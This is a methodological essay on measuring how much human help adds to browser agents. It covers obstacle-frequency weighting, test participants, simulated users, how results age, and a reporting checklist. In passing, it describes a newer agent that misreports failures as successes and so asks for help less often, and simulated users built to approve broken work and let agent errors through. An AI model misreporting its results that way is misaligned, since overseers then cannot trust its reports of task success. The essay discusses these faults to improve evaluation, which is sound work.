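A test in which every task has an obstacle measures the benefit of help on obstructed tasks, not the average benefit across all tasks. The distinction matters especially when researchers choose obstacles because agents fail on them. The BBC banner test by Anupam and colleagues is one of three they designed to reproduce a known problem with high probability. That is a sensible way to study failures, but the resulting failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail on a typical day's tasks. Piao and colleagues give no figures for how often agents meet their three obstacles.

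If each task meets at most one obstacle, the overall gain is a weighted sum:

overall gain = sum of (share of tasks with the obstacle × gain on those tasks) + (share of other tasks × gain on other tasks)

Suppose 10% of tasks meet a covering ad and 5% meet a CAPTCHA. AgentBay reported gains of 70 and 31 percentage points. If a person adds nothing on the remaining 85% of tasks, the overall gain is:

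0.10 × 70 + 0.05 × 31 = 7.0 + 1.55 ≈ 8.6 percentage points

That is far below the unweighted average of the two gains, about 50 points. The answer also varies with the assumed frequencies:

| Tasks with a covering ad | Tasks with a CAPTCHA | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 5% | 8.6 points |
| 20% | 15% | 18.7 points |

If the agent gets past the obstacle but completes the rest of the task only 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, the gain falls from 8.6 points to 5.1. If involving a person instead lowers success by 2 points on the other 85% of tasks, for example through needless interruptions, the gain falls from 8.6 points to 6.9. But a person may also help with problems that the test left out, such as a missing preference, which would raise the total.

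To estimate the frequencies, researchers could take a random sample of tasks that people actually delegate and record the obstacles an agent meets. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, provides usable categories: pages that fail to load, login walls, human-verification checks, blocked requests, regional restrictions, and ads that redirect the browser to another site. A comparison like AgentBay's would also need a category for ads that only cover the page. A sample of 400 tasks would give a rough estimate. If the agent meets a CAPTCHA in 20 of them, the 95% interval for the true frequency is about 3–8%.

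### Which people take part

Developers make poor test users because they know the interface, often know which obstacle is coming, and have an interest in the result. Experts can show how much a person could add under good conditions. Estimating the benefit to customers requires test users who are like those customers, doing tasks they understand.

The choice of people can change the result by several points. In the CAPTCHA tests described earlier, the group with a computer-science background passed 98.8% of the puzzles and the more varied group passed 85.2%. If an agent fails 36% of CAPTCHAs and hands over all of those, the first group would add about 36 points to its pass rate and the second about 31.

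How well people help when they are tired needs a separate test, because varying the order of tasks only spreads fatigue evenly between the modes, and 12 short tasks won't tire anyone as much as a working day. A further 30 people could supervise agents for two hours and then do five of the ten task sets. Comparing them with rested people on the same tasks would show whether the benefit lasts when people are tired.

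### Simulated users

The hybrid arm alone needs 360 runs with a person, so it is tempting to let a language model play that part. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this substitution with customer-service tasks for an online shop. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer:

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
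| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The largest difference between user simulators is about 9 points. In a comparison of agent-only and hybrid modes, it would affect only the hybrid result, because agent-only mode has no user to simulate. If the agent alone had scored 60%, the measured benefit of a user would be from 7 to 16 points, depending on the simulator.

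Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. There were three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in five runs with a simulated user to those it always completed. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%. At some levels the differences were larger, and they went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans and never with the simulator. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Weighted by the number of tasks people did at each level, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

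Some of that error may come from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Selection cannot as easily explain the differences between groups of people. The average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often for the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was nearly 19 points, although one of those two groups had only 22 participants.

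The reasons for failure also differed. In samples of 45 failed conversations each, the researchers attributed 62.2% of failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40.0% with simulated users. Real people misunderstood instructions or followed them only in part. A hybrid test with simulated users could therefore miss the failures that depend on the person, which are among the main things it is supposed to measure. These were text conversations, and simulating someone taking over a browser to close an ad may be harder or easier.

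Checking that a simulator behaves realistically is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early or approving broken work. Three earlier evaluation methods detected six, five and six of the ten. None detected a user who favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones. In hybrid mode, a simulated user who approves broken work would let the agent's errors through while appearing cooperative and realistic.

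The team's method detected all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults. It detected each one as a lower average score over many sessions. Sorting individual sessions was much harder. In one test, a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty sessions kept only 10% of the normal ones. When the team compared six simulators with 351 real sessions, none was best on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, matching the overall behaviour of real users, and preserving each user's goals and requirements. The sessions involved work such as building web apps and games, so the simulators may rank differently on browser tasks.

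Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in the help rule before recruiting people. When a result depends on a simulated user, Wang, He and colleagues recommend repeating it with at least one other simulator or checking it against real people, and reporting whether the conclusion changes. They also warn against using the same family of models for the agent and the simulated user, because the two may share knowledge and biases. Their paper proposes a method without testing it, but the 9-point spread in *Lost in Simulation* is a good reason to follow the advice.

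### How results age

The more tasks an agent completes alone, the less a person can add to its success rate. In April 2025, Xue and colleagues reported that the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on about 61% of tasks, so a person could add at most about 39 percentage points. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, an agent called Hark had reached 97.7% in a human evaluation, which left at most 2.3 points for a person to add. The two evaluations used different raters, and the websites had changed between them, but a gain measured with the first agent clearly would not apply to the second.

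New models may also differ in how reliably they ask for help when they would otherwise fail. Suppose an older agent fails 36% of CAPTCHAs and asks for help in 90% of those cases, and the person solves 95% of what they receive. The person raises the success rate by about 31 percentage points. A newer agent fails 10% of CAPTCHAs but asks for help in 30% of those cases, because it more often mistakes a failure for a success. The person now adds about 3 points. If the newer agent asked as reliably as the older one, the person would add nearly 9.

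Not every change requires a complete new study:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or agent software | All three arms with an agent |
| Help rule or takeover screen | The hybrid arm, plus the other agent arms if the agent's instructions changed |
| Type of user | The hybrid and person-alone arms |
| Design of the ad or CAPTCHA | All four arms for that obstacle |
| Browser or network | The frequency count and all four arms |
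| Judge or scoring program | The scoring of saved runs from every arm |

Researchers can reuse the person-alone results when the model changes, as long as the tasks and the browser stay the same. New hybrid runs need new participants, since the original ones have already seen some of the tasks. If the old model is still available, rerunning a small part of the old agent-only arm is a useful check that the test has not changed.

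### A comparison that mixed mode and product

Web Bench, a 2025 benchmark, shows how easily a difference between products can look like a difference between modes. Its creators are Skyvern, whose own web agent was among those tested, and Halluminate, which builds training environments for agents. It has 5,750 tasks on 452 websites. Some tasks require only reading, while others involve writing, such as filling in a form or logging in.

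According to Skyvern's *Web Bench*, the team ran Operator with a human in the loop as a baseline. The other agents ran alone. In a talk, Wu and Marshall (2025), in *The Current State of Browser Agents*, gave these approximate results:

| | Operator with a person | Best agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks | 80% | 80% |
| All tasks | 75–80% | 67% |

They also said that performance on writing tasks was about 10% lower than on reading tasks for Operator with a person, and at least 50% lower for agents alone, but did not specify whether these were percentage points. The person's help may partly explain the smaller drop, because writing tasks more often involve logins and CAPTCHAs, which a person can deal with.

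But Operator also had its own model and software. Skyvern used the same browser infrastructure only for models that came without their own, and it reports that the infrastructure affected which websites an agent could reach. The benchmark has no results for Operator alone or for another agent with a person, so it can't separate the person's contribution from the product's. Skyvern's account also doesn't explain what the person was allowed to do.

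Running Operator alone on the same tasks would have allowed a direct comparison of its performance with and without a person. Human evaluation cost about $3,000 per agent, so the extra arm would have been affordable for a study of this size. Adding a person to one of the other agents would have shown whether the benefit of human help depended on the product.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a comparison between agent-only and hybrid mode should include:

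- the date, model version, agent software, browser, network, and whether the agent read screenshots, page code or both
- the full instructions the agent received in each mode, including when to ask for help
- what the person could see and do, who could start a takeover, and when the person had to hand back control
- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and their experience and connection to the developers
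- for simulated users, the model, its instructions, and the results with a second simulator or with real people
- the tasks and websites, and whether the sites were live or copies
- how the researchers chose the obstacles, and how often these occur in ordinary use
- the starting state, time limit, number of attempts and order of runs
- the number of runs that started in each arm, including unfinished runs, and every exclusion with its reason
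- the definition of success, who or what judged it, and whether the judge knew the mode
- agreement between judges, corrected for chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions about deployment
- success rates for each obstacle in every arm, with intervals and the paired counts
- how often the agent asked for help, how often it should have asked, and who completed each step
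- the person's total time, including watching, switching and waiting
- harmful actions, rule breaches and disclosures, counted separately from task success
- anonymised logs and the scoring program, so that others can check the results and rescore the runs
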